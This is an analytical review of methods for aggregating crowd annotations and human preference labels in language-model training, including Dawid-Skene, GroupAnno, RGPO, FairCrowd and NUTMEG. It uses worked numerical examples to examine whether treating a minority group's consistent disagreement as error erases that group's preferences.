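Dawid-Skene needs several labels per item. Walter and Irwig (1988) explain why in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* by counting unknowns. With yes-or-no labels, the unknowns are two error rates for each of R annotators and the frequency of the true answer, or 2R + 1 in total. The labels supply 2^R − 1 independent frequencies. With two annotators, there are five unknowns but only three frequencies, while with three annotators there are seven of each. The method would not work on InstructGPT's preference data, which has one label for most comparisons.

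The method also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. But people with the same training may make the same mistakes, and people with the same tastes will disagree with the majority on the same items. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an extension that groups annotators whose answers are correlated and estimates a hidden label for each group, which depends on a single true label shared by all groups. In simulations it was more accurate than ordinary Dawid-Skene. The group labels come close to representing each group's own view, but the extension still treats any departure from the overall label as the group's "collective confusion".

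The starting guess also matters, because the procedure can settle on a local optimum. A majority vote is a natural starting point, but the first estimate of each annotator's reliability is then their agreement with the majority.

Walter and Irwig started this way when they studied three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. The second radiologist appeared to miss 36% of the men with thickened lung linings, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two, and to have about three times their rate of false alarms. Walter and Irwig concluded that this radiologist was either less accurate or was "using different diagnostic strategies". Whether a man's lung lining is thickened is a matter of fact, as are income and reoffending. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of an objective truth "does not always hold", and their examples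 include sentiment analysis and judgements of art.

### Error rates for demographic groups

A new annotator has too few labels for a good estimate of their reliability. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) supplements those labels with information about people of the same gender, age, education and first language. Its method, GroupAnno, gives each demographic group a sensitivity and a specificity, the chances of correctly labelling truly positive and truly negative items (1 − ε⁺ and 1 − ε⁻, but for annotator groups). These rates set the starting estimate, or prior, for each member. Suppose average sensitivity is 70%, and the model subtracts 6 points for annotators under 30 and 4 for non-native speakers. A young non-native speaker then starts at 60%. If this prior counts as much as 20 labels, someone who labels their first five toxic comments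 correctly moves up to 68% ((12 + 5)/25), whereas an estimate without the prior would be 100%. After 200 toxic comments with 180 correct, the estimate is 87%, and the group hardly matters. Group membership therefore most affects the estimates for people who have labelled little, and a large crowdsourcing project may have many of them.

GroupAnno estimates these rates together with the true labels and a text classifier, starting from the majority vote as in the example above.

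Evidence that groups differ comes from Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten people. On comments that both groups had judged, native English speakers marked 16.93% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.80%. Women marked 16.37% and men 12.06%, while people over 30 marked 15.08% and younger people 12.51%. All these differences were in the same direction when annotators judged personal attacks and aggression.

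Liu and colleagues had no true labels for these comments, so they turned such differences into error rates by scoring each annotator against the majority vote. Age had a significant effect on sensitivity and specificity in all three datasets. Education had none, although its raw gap on toxicity was as wide as the gap for age. Language had the widest raw gap on toxicity, but it had no significant effect on sensitivity there and only a weak one on specificity.

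So the groups differ, but this test can't show which is wrong. Measured against a majority vote, a group with a broad definition of toxicity will tend to have low specificity, and a group with a narrow one will tend to have low sensitivity, even if everyone in both groups applies their definition without error.

The next table compares GroupAnno with majority voting and with LFC-binary, an older method that estimates error rates for individuals but ignores groups. The figures for the two simulations and the meeting transcripts are the share of true labels each method recovered. The figure for Wikipedia is the accuracy of a classifier trained with each method.

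| Test | Source of the true labels | Majority vote | Individual rates only | GroupAnno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, "circle" | Set by the researchers | 71.6% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Simulated data, "moon" | Set by the researchers | 75.1% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Meeting transcripts | Known for 20% of the training data | 78.6% | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia, aggression | Main text gives none | 80.3% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
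| Wikipedia, personal attacks | Main text gives none | 77.9% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | Main text gives none | 79.1% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

In the simulations, GroupAnno estimated every group rate to within six percentage points. This shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, because the researchers built a single true label and fixed group error rates into the data. The transcripts, in which annotators marked whether a speaker was exchanging information, are a more realistic test. But only five people labelled them, and a group of one or two people tells us little about a demographic.

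Most of the improvement over majority voting comes from estimating individual reliability. Adding groups gains a further 0.4 to 1.4 points. The case for modelling individuals is therefore much stronger than for modelling groups, at least when each individual has provided enough labels. The majority-vote figures for Wikipedia look oddly low. Annotators marked only about one comment in seven as toxic, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would probably score higher than 79%.

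Liu and colleagues barely defend the assumption that each item has one true label. They write that "different groups hold different evaluation criteria in the same task", which sounds like different standards, but they call the result bias and model it as departure from the true label.

### Reliability in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid-Skene to language model training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator over three possible answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It uses no demographic information. An annotator's reliability score is their chance of giving the "true" answer, averaged across the three cases.

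RGPO then does two things with these estimates. It replaces the vote on each pair with the most probable true preference and drops pairs whose most probable answer is a tie. It also gives each remaining pair a weight according to how far reliable annotators agree:

s = 1 − H

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. Tanh is an S-shaped function, and λ, normally 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. With four equally reliable annotators, the formula as printed gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 pair 0.59 and a 2–2 pair 0.50. An evenly split pair that stays in the data therefore has more than half the influence of a unanimous one, so dropping ties is harsher than down-weighting them.

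The weighted pairs are used to train a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, or with one of two similar methods, SimPO and IPO. Huang and colleagues tested all three methods on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, including experts. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one person. "Annotator 3" is whoever was listed third for a given comparison, so the method may be estimating the reliability of a mixture of people.

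They measured success by the win rate against answers from GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. RGPO raised the win rate in 32 of 36 comparisons with ordinary training, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. For Qwen trained with SimPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 73.09% to 80.05%. Most gains with DPO and IPO were smaller, and for Qwen trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1%.

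An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows where the improvement comes from. These results are for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |
| Without reliability estimation | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Without agreement weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |

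Most of the gain comes from estimating annotator reliability. The agreement weights add almost nothing on their own, but about a point when combined with the estimated labels. Dropping labels that annotators had marked as unsure or random guesses gave a score of 36.08%, compared with 45.20% for RGPO, so self-reported confidence doesn't account for the whole gain.

RGPO also discards far more data than a vote with equal weights. On MultiPref, it labelled 29.03% of pairs as ties, compared with 12.27% for the vote. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 31.90% and 11.71%. Both kinds of training exclude ties, so RGPO had 19% fewer pairs to learn from on MultiPref and 23% fewer on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO cut training time on MultiPref by about 19%, as one would expect from the smaller dataset alone.

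They interpret the extra ties as ambiguous pairs on which a simple vote would have forced a decision, and this is probably true of many of them. But they observe that annotators tend to agree on factual and mathematical tasks and disagree on creative writing and subjective advice, so the discarded pairs probably include many matters of taste. If two groups reliably prefer opposite answers, their votes can look much like those of people who can't decide.

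Dropping such a pair can be better for a minority than taking a majority vote. If three annotators prefer one answer and a fourth prefers the other, a majority vote trains the model on the majority's choice, while dropping the pair trains it on neither. The minority still loses any influence its label would have had if the model had trained on each label separately. Neither benchmark reports results by annotator group, so we can't tell from higher win rates whose preferences the model now serves better.

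RGPO has the most explicit defence of the single-truth assumption among the methods in this section. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", but say it is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and describe it as a statistical summary of diverse and conflicting labels. This is a reasonable description of the output, since any developer who trains one model has to combine people's preferences somehow. It fits less well with the reliability scores, which measure how often each person matches that summary and are used to give less weight to people who match it less often. If the summary is only a compromise, disagreeing with it doesn't show that someone is unreliable.

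### Adding a fairness constraint

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of combined labels. If annotators share a bias against some of the people they judge, adding annotators may not remove it and can make it worse. As an extreme case, suppose each annotator gives a positive label to 60% of one subject group and 50% of another, and their votes depend on nothing else. The gap between the groups is 10 percentage points for each annotator, 18 for a majority vote of five and 29 for a majority vote of fifteen.

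Singer and colleagues prove, however, that when votes carry information about the truth and reliable annotators sufficiently outweigh unreliable ones, the gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast as the crowd grows.

Their algorithm, FairCrowd, adjusts the labels after a majority vote, Dawid-Skene or any other method has combined them. It enforces demographic parity, which requires that the share of positive labels differ between two subject groups by no more than a chosen limit. Normally an item gets a positive label if its estimated probability of being positive is above 50%. FairCrowd moves this cut-off in opposite directions for the two groups:

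cut-off = ½ ± β / (2π)

π is the group's share of the items, and β is an adjustment that the algorithm sets to meet the limit with as few expected errors as possible. If the groups are equally large and β is 0.1, the cut-offs become 60% and 40%. Items exactly on a cut-off may get a random label.

Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on predictions about defendants in the COMPAS data, on toxic comments and on hate speech. On the first two, its labels were more accurate than those from an earlier method that flips labels until the groups match, especially under strict fairness limits. On hate speech, it was competitive with that method. For the COMPAS defendants, equalising majority-vote labels across groups reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

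On the toxicity data, majority voting beat two methods that weight annotators by estimated reliability, Dawid-Skene and a version of it that learned error rates from the true labels. Singer and colleagues suggest this happened because the annotators were already highly reliable and many had labelled too few comments for good estimates. Equal weights can therefore work better when annotators differ little or have provided few labels.

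FairCrowd assumes every item has a true label and is designed to stay as close to it as its fairness constraint allows. Singer and colleagues admit that this truth "may still be unfair", and they chose demographic parity as the constraint partly because checking it doesn't require the true labels. But FairCrowd protects the groups that items are about, so it could equalise toxicity labels between comments that mention a minority and comments that don't, while consistently overruling annotators from that minority.

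## The objection that a shared preference is counted as error

Critics of group error rates argue that questions of taste or values often have no right answer, so researchers who count a group's consistent answers as mistakes misread a preference. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, make this argument about combined labels in general. They write that people who rely on majority votes or expert rulings assume that a single correct label always exists and that the majority or the expert has probably found it. They point out that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about hate speech, and conclude that "Annotators are not interchangeable".

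They concede that some annotators disagree with the majority because they were careless or misunderstood the task. They propose that researchers publish each annotator's labels and, where they can do so responsibly, demographic details. But a method like GroupAnno needs these same records to estimate a group's error rate, so publishing them doesn't protect a minority unless researchers also change how they use them.

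There is evidence that carelessness doesn't explain much of the disagreement between annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks for misreading in HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators classify posts and highlight the words that justify their choice. On posts that split annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", the highlights of people who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of people who chose the same label (an average of 0.586 versus 0.568, on a scale from 0 to 1). Inattentive readers would probably have highlighted different words. But the annotators may have understood the two categories differently, and clearer instructions could have removed that kind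 of disagreement.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, criticize statistical correction more directly. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and describe a "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which researchers treat annotators as faulty instruments and mistake pluralism for error. They argue that agreement scores encourage this, because removing the people or labels that diverge raises the score. They also report that workers who fear losing pay try to guess what the requester wants, which would hide a group's preference before any correction begins.

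The review documents a common habit, but it doesn't measure how much preference a correction removes. One of its examples, medical datasets in which hospital logos served as a proxy for the diagnosis, is a flaw in the data and involves no group's preference. To preserve pluralism, the review also recommends a "soft" version of Dawid-Skene, which gives probabilities instead of one label. But the probability that B is the true answer is different from the share of people who prefer B. If eight annotators choose A, two choose B and all have a 10% error rate, ordinary Dawid-Skene gives B a probability of about 1 in 530,000, although a fifth of the annotators chose it.

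### What a pooled reward does with hidden groups

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how a pooled reward, which gives each response one score for everybody, combines the preferences of different groups. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's group.

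They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The values in the table below are invented, with 80% of users coming from high-income families.

| Response about | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
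|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus life | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 90% |
| College sports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |

The grant has the highest average value because it matters so much to the few who need it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward ranks responses by the last column, the average probability of beating another response, so the grant comes last. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for each rival that a voter ranks below them. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

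The Borda count can disagree with majority rule. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 70% because everybody prefers it to Z. The pooled reward therefore ranks Y first, even though most annotators prefer X. A minority can do well or badly under this rule, depending on which other responses are in the data.

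A further theorem shows that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't see this as purely a loss. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

They also tested whether a reward model can at least detect hidden context. Their model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and they trained it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without saying which was which. So the method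 can show that something is missing, but not whether it is a group's preference or ordinary inconsistency, because their definition of hidden context includes both.

### One dispute, worked through

To see what group error rates add, suppose 80% of annotators belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. Annotators in both groups make mistakes 10% of the time. The groups prefer the same response in four out of five comparisons. In the rest, the majority prefers A and the minority prefers B.

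A researcher who takes the majority's answer as true will nevertheless find that the minority makes more errors. Its members depart from that answer 10% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 90% of the time on contested ones, where they match it only by slipping:

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 26%

The majority's estimated error rate is 10%, which is correct.

On a contested comparison, 26 of every 100 uncorrected labels favor B. Of these, 18 come from minority annotators who prefer B and 8 from majority annotators who chose it by mistake. Only 20% of annotators prefer B, so a perfect correction would reduce its share of labels from 26% to 20%, and only a reduction below 20% would erase minority preferences.

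The table shows how much support for B each method would learn.

| Method | Errors measured against the majority's answer (rates of 10% and 26%) | Errors measured against each group's own usual answer (10% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26% | 26% |
| One shared preference, fitted through the error rates | 7% | 20% |
| Surrogate loss | 27% | 20% |
| One true label inferred from each panel of ten | 0.5% | 2% |

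### Why two corrections give opposite results

The shared-preference method assumes that everyone has the same probability p of preferring B, and that each group's flip rate then distorts its labels. With the estimated rates, the predicted share of labels for B is:

majority: 0.10 + 0.80p

minority: 0.26 + 0.48p

In fact, 10% of the majority's labels and 90% of the minority's favour B. No value of p fits both shares, and the value that makes the labels most probable is about 7%. The minority's labels have little influence on this result because there are fewer of them and because the formula already allows for 26% of them to favour B by mistake. At p = 7%, the model predicts that 29% of the minority's labels will favour B, but 90% do. A developer who compared predictions with labels for each group would notice this gap, but one who looked only at overall accuracy might not.

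The effect on the trained system is larger than the percentages suggest. If the system starts out giving both answers equally often and the penalty strength is again τ = 0.5, the uncorrected reward makes it give A about 8 times as often as B. The ratio is 16 to 1 with the correct figure of 20%, and about 160 to 1 with 7%.

The more often a minority disagrees, the less its labels count. If one comparison in twenty is contested, the minority's estimated error rate is 14% and B keeps 17% support. If half are contested, the estimated rate is 50%, so the method treats the minority's labels as random and support for B falls to zero.

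A common error rate of 10% would recover the correct 20% for B. A common rate measured against the majority's answer would be 13%, because most annotators belong to the majority, and would still leave B with 17%. Most of the damage therefore comes from assigning the minority's disagreement to the minority alone.

The surrogate loss has the opposite effect, because it corrects each group's share of labels separately. The corrected support for B is zero in the majority and (0.90 − 0.26)/(1 − 2 × 0.26), or 133%, in the minority. The average across all annotators is 27%, so the correction slightly overstates the minority's preference rather than erasing it.

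The formula gives an impossible share of 133% because Wang and colleagues assume constant flip rates, which don't hold here. The minority departs from the supposed truth on 10% of ordinary comparisons and 90% of contested ones, so a single rate of 26% is wrong for both. On an ordinary comparison where everyone prefers A, the same formula gives B −7% support, which pushes the reward gap as wide as training allows. The surrogate loss thus keeps the minority's preference but distorts the rewards on comparisons that nobody disputes.

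### How group rates change a vote

Methods that reduce each panel's labels to one inferred true label before training almost eliminate B, with or without group-specific error rates. With panels of eight majority and two minority annotators, a simple majority vote with ties broken at random picks B on about 2% of contested comparisons, and only when several majority annotators mislabel the same comparison. Weighting the votes by group error rates reduces this to 0.5%.

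Group rates do more harm on other comparisons. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) gives the best weight for the vote of an annotator who is right with probability w, assuming that w is known:

weight = ln(w / (1 − w))

A majority annotator's vote has a weight of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, and a minority annotator's has ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. Two majority annotators therefore outvote three minority ones, by 4.39 to 3.14, and would also outvote four. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proposes a simpler weight, which is proportional to 2w − 1 when there are two possible answers. Here w is 0.90 for the majority and 0.74 for the minority. This weight reduces the majority's advantage, but two majority annotators still outvote three minority ones, by 1.60 to 1.44.

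These weights apply to every comparison, including those where the groups want the same thing. Suppose the question is which of two summaries is more accurate, and two majority annotators disagree with three minority ones. Since everyone is equally careful, the three are right with a probability of 90%, but the weighted vote assigns their answer a probability of 22%. This split is rare, because both majority annotators have to be wrong at the same time, so overall accuracy falls very little. But minority votes still lose more than half their weight on questions unrelated to the dispute.

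A group that is outvoted on one question can still vote with full weight on the next, but a group with a high estimated error rate has less influence on every question. This weighting also gives members a reason to hide their views, since an annotator who knew how the weights worked could protect their influence on other questions by choosing A when they prefer B.

### Scoring each group against its own answer

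The false error rate disappears if the researcher measures each annotator against the usual answer of their own group. Minority annotators depart from that answer only when they make a mistake, so their measured error rate is 10% on every kind of comparison. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method based on this principle. The method assumes that every item has one correct label per group, and that an annotator either gives that label or answers without regard to the item. It estimates the labels and each annotator's competence together.

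Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene, majority voting and three similar methods got more of the minority's answers wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes each item has one correct answer. Ivey and colleagues warn that the older methods can lead developers to mistake good annotators for bad ones.

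The simulation follows NUTMEG's assumptions, so the method was likely to do well. NUTMEG also needs a lot of data about small groups. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's answers with 92% accuracy. At 10%, the method would have needed more than fifteen. With real labels, training on NUTMEG's output improved predictions of how each group would rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

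NUTMEG gives each group its own labels, but a developer could instead use only its error rates and train one reward for everybody. In the example, this would give B the correct 20% under either the shared-preference method or the surrogate loss. It would not help a method that infers one true label per comparison, because even with equal weights a 20% minority will nearly always lose the vote.

The objection holds when developers fit a shared preference and measure errors against the majority's answer, because group-specific correction then erases the minority's view. Changing that reference answer is enough to prevent this. Inferring a single label erases the view whatever the reference answer, and group-specific error rates then also weaken the minority's vote elsewhere. A separate reward for each group would avoid averaging preferences across groups, but developers would still need a sensible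 reference answer to decide which labels are mistakes.

### A shared reward fitted to real annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, come close to the combination that the critics fear. They train one reward model for everybody on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, and estimate each annotator's "rationality" from details such as age, gender, religion, ethnicity and marital status. Rationality, σ, multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

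P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(r_A − r_B)))

An annotator with a high σ nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward, and one with σ = 0 chooses at random. If σ is negative, the annotator tends to choose the response with the lower reward, which the paper describes as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". A group that consistently wanted something different from the majority could receive a negative σ for that reason alone.

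The published estimates are hard to interpret as differences in competence. Compared with the baseline groups, being aged 55 to 64 adds 0.283 to σ, living in the United States adds 0.158, never having married adds 0.130, and speaking fluent English adds only 0.009. There is no obvious reason why never having married would improve someone's judgement fourteen times as much as speaking fluent English. A simpler explanation is that the estimates partly measure how closely a group's tastes match the shared reward, though they could also reflect differences in how careful the groups were.

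This model has a milder effect than one based on flip rates. If it were fitted to the invented example with the majority's σ set to 1, it would give the minority a σ of about 0.6 and leave B with about 19% support, close to the true share. It would still describe the minority annotators as less rational, even though they are just as careful. In a later survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe variation between PRISM's users as "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance" and say that the main challenge is deciding whose utility to estimate.

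### When the minority is simply wrong

Defenders of group-specific correction can reply that some minorities are wrong. Suppose A names Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president, B names Jacob Zuma, and one group of annotators reliably chooses B because its members haven't followed the news. The group's 26% really is an error rate in this case. Preserving its 20% support for B would make the system name Zuma about once in 17 answers. The shared-preference method would cut this to about once in 160, and inferring a single label would almost eliminate it. Both reductions are good results here, though they would count as erasure on a question of taste.

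Whether this reply works depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public.

If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers may overrule them freely, and a group's error rate is how often its members choose differently from how the designers would have. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected contractors using agreement with their own labels. A stable minority preference has no special claim in such a project, but the reference answer should come from the designers rather than the majority of annotators, who may also differ from them. Coyne also objects to companies that present such a system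 as reflecting the public's judgement, because they appear to hand the public a responsibility that they have kept.

When annotators provide evidence about facts, Coyne accepts that developers may favour those with expertise and even exclude those without it. When they provide evidence about what a community thinks, the fact to estimate is how opinion is divided. In the worked example, the right answer would be 20% for B, and the single-truth assumption gives a wrong one. If annotators have authority, a majority may legitimately settle the matter by outvoting the minority, but this doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

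Even on factual questions, the majority's answer is an unreliable reference. Coyne notes that people outside a group often can't anticipate how a decision will harm it. Suppose A and B are two descriptions of a disability, and only the 20% of annotators who live with it can tell that A is misleading. Measured against the truth, the minority's error rate is 10% and the majority's is 26%. The labels would be the same as before, and a method that starts from the majority vote would assign the two rates to the wrong groups.

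A defender can avoid this by measuring error rates on questions with independently verified answers. Those rates should apply only to similar questions, which fits Coyne's recommendation that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and treat each one differently. Suppose the minority consists mostly of non-native speakers who err on 20% of factual comparisons but on only 10% of comparisons between two tones of voice. If a developer fitted a shared preference and used the 20% rate for tone as well, support for the minority's favourite tone would fall from 20% to 12%, even though the rate was correct for factual questions.

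## The view that many recorded choices are not preferences

The arguments so far assume that an annotator who chose B either preferred it or made a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the annotator may have had no preference and chosen only because the task required an answer. If this happens often, protecting every disagreement from correction or giving each group its own reward preserves a lot of noise. They want developers to check whether recorded choices are preferences before arguing about how to combine them.

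The idea comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many people answered almost at random, which suggested they had no stable opinion to report. Later researchers explained that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers "non-attitudes". Unlike a slip, such as Anna hitting the wrong button, a non-attitude can't be prevented by taking more care, because concentrating harder won't give someone a view on which of two greetings is better.

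People also construct preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Patients choose differently when a doctor describes a 90% survival rate than when the doctor describes a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues don't dismiss such choices as pure noise. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, they accept that this can be a weak preference worth training on, and the Bradley-Terry formula would represent it as a reward gap of 1.1. They distinguish four kinds of response, shown here with examples from PRISM:

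| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Scores one annotator gave to identical content | Proposed treatment | Cases (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made up on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question, interpret with caution | 14 |
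| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task or of attention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections | Train on it | 1 |

### How often people contradict themselves

The evidence comes from two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to language models and score the responses with a slider, which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) wanted to study disagreement as a signal, so they asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

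Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and the researchers required at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.91%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.66%).

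The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was worse than the other, so the researchers expected different ratings. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator sensibly rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. Counting only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction leaves 78 cases, or 11.6%.

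Whether two requests are equivalent is itself debatable. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged these requests equivalent, but annotators on average rated the second 15 points lower, so many of them may have seen a difference.

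The PRISM figure has other problems. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and responses, so in the others the annotator may have liked one response better. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold applied to a much wider pool of pairs gives an inconsistency rate of 55%. The 19.91% is also hard to reconcile with the reported average gap of 23.7 points across the 683 pairs. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, but the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues examined closely differed by 35.

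Those were the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. Sorting them into the four kinds took judgement. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could not think of a stable preference someone might have about the content. They put all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, in this category, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based ones. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as support for their categories, but they had assigned the categories partly by content type. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. And since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the 57% they classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

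Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and none of those was a non-attitude. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a minority's choice on a question like the care home expresses no preference.

These people probably did not change their minds over time either. Kirk and colleagues describe no retest, and from the second turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two responses sampled from the same model, which could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the model answers a thank-you by mentioning its earlier tips on investing. It is unlikely to have written the same reply word for word in two separate conversations, so the annotator who scored it 100 and 50 probably saw both copies at once. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the sliders started in the middle, some of the gaps between scores might come from sliders that the annotator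 never moved.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first rated a response "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better". Two InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so people may disagree with themselves about as often as with each other, although the tasks were different.

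At least two explanations fit a repeat rate of 68%. If people have a firm preference on every pair but record the wrong choice 20% of the time, they will repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If they have a firm preference on only 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the rate is also 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68%. Noise correction assumes something like the first explanation, under which it can recover the preference. Under the second, most pairs have no preference to recover. The retest is too small to settle this. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

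The researchers responded by keeping only the 291 clear preferences out of 673 for their reward model. This removes unreliable choices, but also mild preferences that people really hold.

### Inconsistency without careless groups

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of people are more inconsistent than others. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

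inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in this ratio among 97 annotators. Of the variation that remained, about 11% lay between annotators and 51% between themes. Small group differences could still exist, but the result counts against assuming that a group is careless. In these data, inconsistency also seems to depend more on the topic than on the person, which is a problem for any method that gives each person or group a fixed error rate.

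However, the more inconsistent annotators, those with high ratios, also rated harm lower. The more inconsistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing these annotators therefore makes the combined judgement stricter as well as less noisy.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the ratio measures. Suppose an annotator scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts range from safety advice to instructions, and would give the same scores tomorrow. If this annotator's other ratings are equally spread out, the ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Someone who scores everything about self-harm near 100 gets a much lower ratio and a higher average. The permissive annotators may therefore be people who draw finer distinctions.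 If so, filtering them out would erase a stable minority view, even though the filter uses no information about groups.

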